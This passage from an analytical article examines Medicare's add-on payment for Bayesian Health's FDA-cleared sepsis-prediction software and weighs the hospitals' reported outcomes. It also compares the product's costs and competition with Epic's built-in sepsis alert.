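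The device still had to pass the cost test. Under the regulation, which eCFR reproduces, CMS compares the charges for the whole case, not the price of the technology, with a threshold. Software that costs $95 can therefore pass if the patients it is used on have expensive stays.

This year's results suggest how much the easier route helps. In the final rule, CMS approved 16 of the 17 remaining applications for Breakthrough devices and three of the seven that had to pass all three tests. (National Law Review also reports 19 approvals in total.) One of the four products rejected in the second group was Command Center, subscription software that works inside the hospital record and recommends insulin doses. CMS decided it was too similar to a 2017 product to count as new, and had earlier raised concerns about whether it improved care. Most of the applications were for drugs and implants, so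 the approval rates are an imperfect comparison, but Command Center is fairly similar to the sepsis software.

CMS had proposed the payment before Bayesian Health's device had clearance, on condition that the FDA authorized it by 1 May 2026. The FDA did so on 30 April, so Bayesian Health qualified. The timing doesn't show that the deadline influenced the FDA's decision. CMS rejected the 17th Breakthrough application, for heart-imaging software called the CARA System, because it had no authorization by 1 May.

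HFMA wrote that the company applied for a device that predicts sepsis "within the next 4 days." The FDA cleared it to predict sepsis within 24 hours. The longer period may be an error, or the company may have narrowed its claim during the FDA's review. CMS pays only for a use that the FDA has authorized, so the 24-hour period applies to Medicare payment.

Most commenters supported the proposed payment. Others raised concerns about the device's performance, or argued that a sepsis alert is an ordinary running cost that hospitals should pay for themselves. CMS correctly replied to the concerns about performance that its rules don't require proof of clinical improvement for a Breakthrough device, but this left those concerns unanswered. The payment approval is therefore not evidence that Medicare examined the claim of 18% fewer deaths.

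In the same rule, CMS abolished the exemption for applications from fiscal 2028 onward, with a temporary exception for some products already in development. It argued that the exemption may have weakened companies' incentive to collect data on whether patients do better. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, supported the change. Many other commenters objected that Breakthrough devices need early funding to come into use, and that CMS had not shown that the old rules led to bad approvals or wasted spending.

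The Bayesian Health device keeps its eligibility, but it is hard to tell whether it would have passed the full test. CMS doesn't require peer-reviewed trials or direct comparisons, so the 2022 study might have been enough. But the company would have had to show an improvement over the alerts that hospitals already use, and the 2022 study didn't compare the device with any other alert.

### What hospitals report

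MedCity News names four health systems that use the software: Johns Hopkins, Cleveland Clinic, MemorialCare in California and University of Rochester Medicine. Johns Hopkins holds equity in the company, and Healthcare Brew reports that Cleveland Clinic, which has 23 hospitals, has invested an undisclosed amount.

The table lists the results that the three newer users have reported, with the comparison behind each where one is clear.

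| Health system | Reported result | Who reported it | Compared with | Study cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MemorialCare | Mortality 3.6 percentage points lower when staff engage with the alert | James Leo, a MemorialCare executive | Apparently, alerts that staff did not engage with | None |
| MemorialCare | Time to antibiotics halved when staff engage within an hour | Leo | Not stated | None |
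| MemorialCare | More than twice the sensitivity, and far fewer alerts | Leo | The hospitals' previous tool | None |
| Cleveland Clinic | Less illness and shorter stays, no figures | Johns Hopkins, through epocrates | Not stated | None |
| University of Rochester | Less illness and shorter stays, no figures | Johns Hopkins, through epocrates | Not stated | None |

MemorialCare's figure for deaths is the most specific, and it resembles the Johns Hopkins result, a difference of 4.6 points before adjustment and 3.3 after. The similarity could mean that the benefit carries over to other hospitals, or equally that the same bias does, since both results compare patients whose clinicians acted on an alert with patients whose clinicians didn't. Using a similar comparison, Nemati and colleagues found a difference in deaths from coin flips.

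Leo didn't tell MedCity News how many patients the figure covers, or whether anyone adjusted it for how sick they were. If about 18% of the patients died, it would take nearly 900 patients in each group to distinguish a 3.6-point gap from chance. It is also unclear whether engaging with an alert means confirming it or just evaluating it, a distinction that greatly changed the results for antibiotic timing at Johns Hopkins.

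The halved time to antibiotics has the same problem, because clinicians tend to respond fastest to obvious cases. Leo's figure of 90% adoption in the emergency department could mean 90% of clinicians or 90% of alerts.

The comparison with the previous tool is more promising because it doesn't depend on how staff responded. If sensitivity more than doubled and the new tool catches about 79% of cases, as in the FDA's study, the old one caught fewer than 40%. Finding twice as many cases with fewer alerts would be a clear improvement for nurses and doctors, if MemorialCare counted sepsis cases the same way for both tools.

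MemorialCare staff also worked with the company to map how emergency departments, wards and intensive care units handled sepsis, and clinicians approved new procedures before the launch. Leo called the project a chance for staff "to rethink early identification and treatment of sepsis." These changes are probably good for patients, but they make it harder to attribute any improvement to the algorithm.

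Healthcare Brew reports that Cleveland Clinic tested the technology in 2023 but gives no results for the hospital group. Saria said these tests had helped to prove the technology's usefulness. James Morrison, who chairs the clinic's sepsis committee, was more reserved, calling sepsis detection one way that advanced technology "can meaningfully support clinicians and improve patient outcomes."

### Competing with the alert that is already there

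At most hospitals, the Johns Hopkins system's main rival is the alert from their record system's supplier. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* calls Epic's original model a "technical flop" but notes that Epic has a retooled version. It also mentions startups testing their own models and a team using large language models to search clinicians' notes for signs of sepsis.

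Price is one reason hospitals may not choose the most accurate product. A hypothetical hospital with 15,000 admissions a year, paying $95 for each, would spend about $1.4 million a year on the product. If 5,000 of those stays qualified for Medicare's inpatient payments, and half of those cost the hospital at least $95 more than Medicare pays, the add-on would bring in about $155,000, or 11% of what the hospital spent on the product. Medicare money does reduce "the financial barrier to adoption," as the epocrates page for clinicians said it should, but the hospital in this example would still pay most of the bill.

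At the same price and with sepsis in 3% of patients, the hospital would pay about $3,200 for each patient with sepsis, or $4,000 for each case the software catches. Clinicians would have caught many of those cases without it. The hospital may recover some of this money because it receives a fixed payment and keeps what it saves when a patient goes home sooner. The TREWS team found shorter stays after prompt confirmation, but that estimate has the same weaknesses as the one for deaths.

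Epic's built-in alert is also more convenient. A hospital that already has a contract with Epic doesn't need to connect another company's software to its records, check that software's security or pay for separate support. A busy information technology department may choose the built-in alert for this reason alone.

Accuracy is harder for a hospital to compare than price. No published study has run the Bayesian Health software and Epic's revised model on the same patients, so a hospital that wanted to compare them would have to run both silently for months and have physicians review the cases.

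Even then, the more accurate algorithm might not help more patients. Asher Perzigian, a consultant at Accenture, told Healthcare Brew that "even highly accurate systems may struggle" if clinicians get too many alerts, lack confidence in them or can't easily act on them. Bayesian Health makes a similar argument when it sells help with training and procedures along with the algorithm, and the high response rate at Johns Hopkins supports that argument.

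The company has two other advantages over a built-in alert. The FDA has checked its software's accuracy, which a hospital can cite to its safety committee. The software also qualifies for the add-on payment, while CMS approved no sepsis alert from a record-system supplier for fiscal 2027. The payment will end by October 2029, and hospitals will then have to decide whether the software is worth its full price.
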